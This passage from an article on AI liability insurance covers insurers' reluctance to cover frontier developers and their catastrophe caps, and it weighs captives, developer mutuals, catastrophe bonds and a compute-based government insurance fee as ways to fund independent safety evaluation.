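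In January 2026, Trout wrote that the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough insurance, with insurers "balking" at lawsuits worth billions of dollars. Trout added that insurers did not want to cover AI catastrophes explicitly.

It is unclear whether any insurer pays for evaluations of frontier models. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose authors include two people from AIUC, recommended that insurers join AI companies, donors and investors in funding checks on the quality of audits. It also urged governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks.

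Koivula and Tlaie suggest a less direct route, in which insurers offer large discounts to developers that undergo credible outside evaluation. A 3 million dollar evaluation would pay for itself if it cut the developer's premium by more than that. But the discount gives developers without insurance no reason to be evaluated.

### Disasters larger than any policy

Unlike a single car crash, an AI disaster might bankrupt a large insurer. For comparison, Trout cites the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which cost about 10 billion dollars worldwide, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States around 16 trillion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers 32.5 billion dollars, many limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the government had to step in. AI losses could also arrive together, because a fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of users.

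Insurers protect themselves by capping what they will pay, which also gives them less reason to learn about losses above the cap. With a cap of 1 billion dollars, an insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs 1 billion or 1 trillion. It would have no financial reason to buy a new test that showed which of two models was more likely to cause the larger disaster. The developer's incentive is limited in much the same way, because a company can't lose more than everything it has.

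Trout argues that insurers are still well suited to covering rare disasters. They can't rely on thousands of small claims averaging out, so their only way to control the loss is to study the danger, watch the customer and insist on safeguards. This argument holds only if the cap is high enough for a disaster to cause them a serious loss.

The largest companies might get around compulsory insurance by owning their insurer. According to Trout, Google and Microsoft already have such insurers, called captives. A captive can hardly be independent of its parent, so a law that accepted captives would leave developers to inspect themselves.

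He would prefer developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did, which would give each of them a stake in its rivals' safety. If five developers shared losses equally and one caused 5 billion dollars of damage, each of the other four would lose 1 billion. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) published a proposal that would push developers toward a mutual by making them share liability for each other's catastrophes. The proposal notes that many of the largest American law firms have formed mutuals despite competing with each other.

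A careful developer might still refuse to join a mutual with a reckless one, even at a lower premium. The mutual could not simply exclude the reckless one, because American insurers' partial exemption from competition law does not extend to boycotts. If developers failed to form a mutual, Trout would want the government to require catastrophe cover and more or less force insurers to provide it jointly.

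Investors could supply some of the money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which regulators could require developers to issue. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose their money if a defined disaster happened. They would have good reason to want an honest evaluation of the developer's models. But if there were many bondholders, each could wait for another to pay for the evaluation, as investors did with credit ratings. The bond's terms would therefore have to provide for it.

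For the largest losses, Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government insurance programme. Developers of models above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on the computing power it used. The fee would work much like the levy for accounting oversight. Independent experts would propose and carry out research on the risks. The fee would fund this research, which no single developer has enough reason to pay for, whether or not the government could cover the full cost of a disaster.
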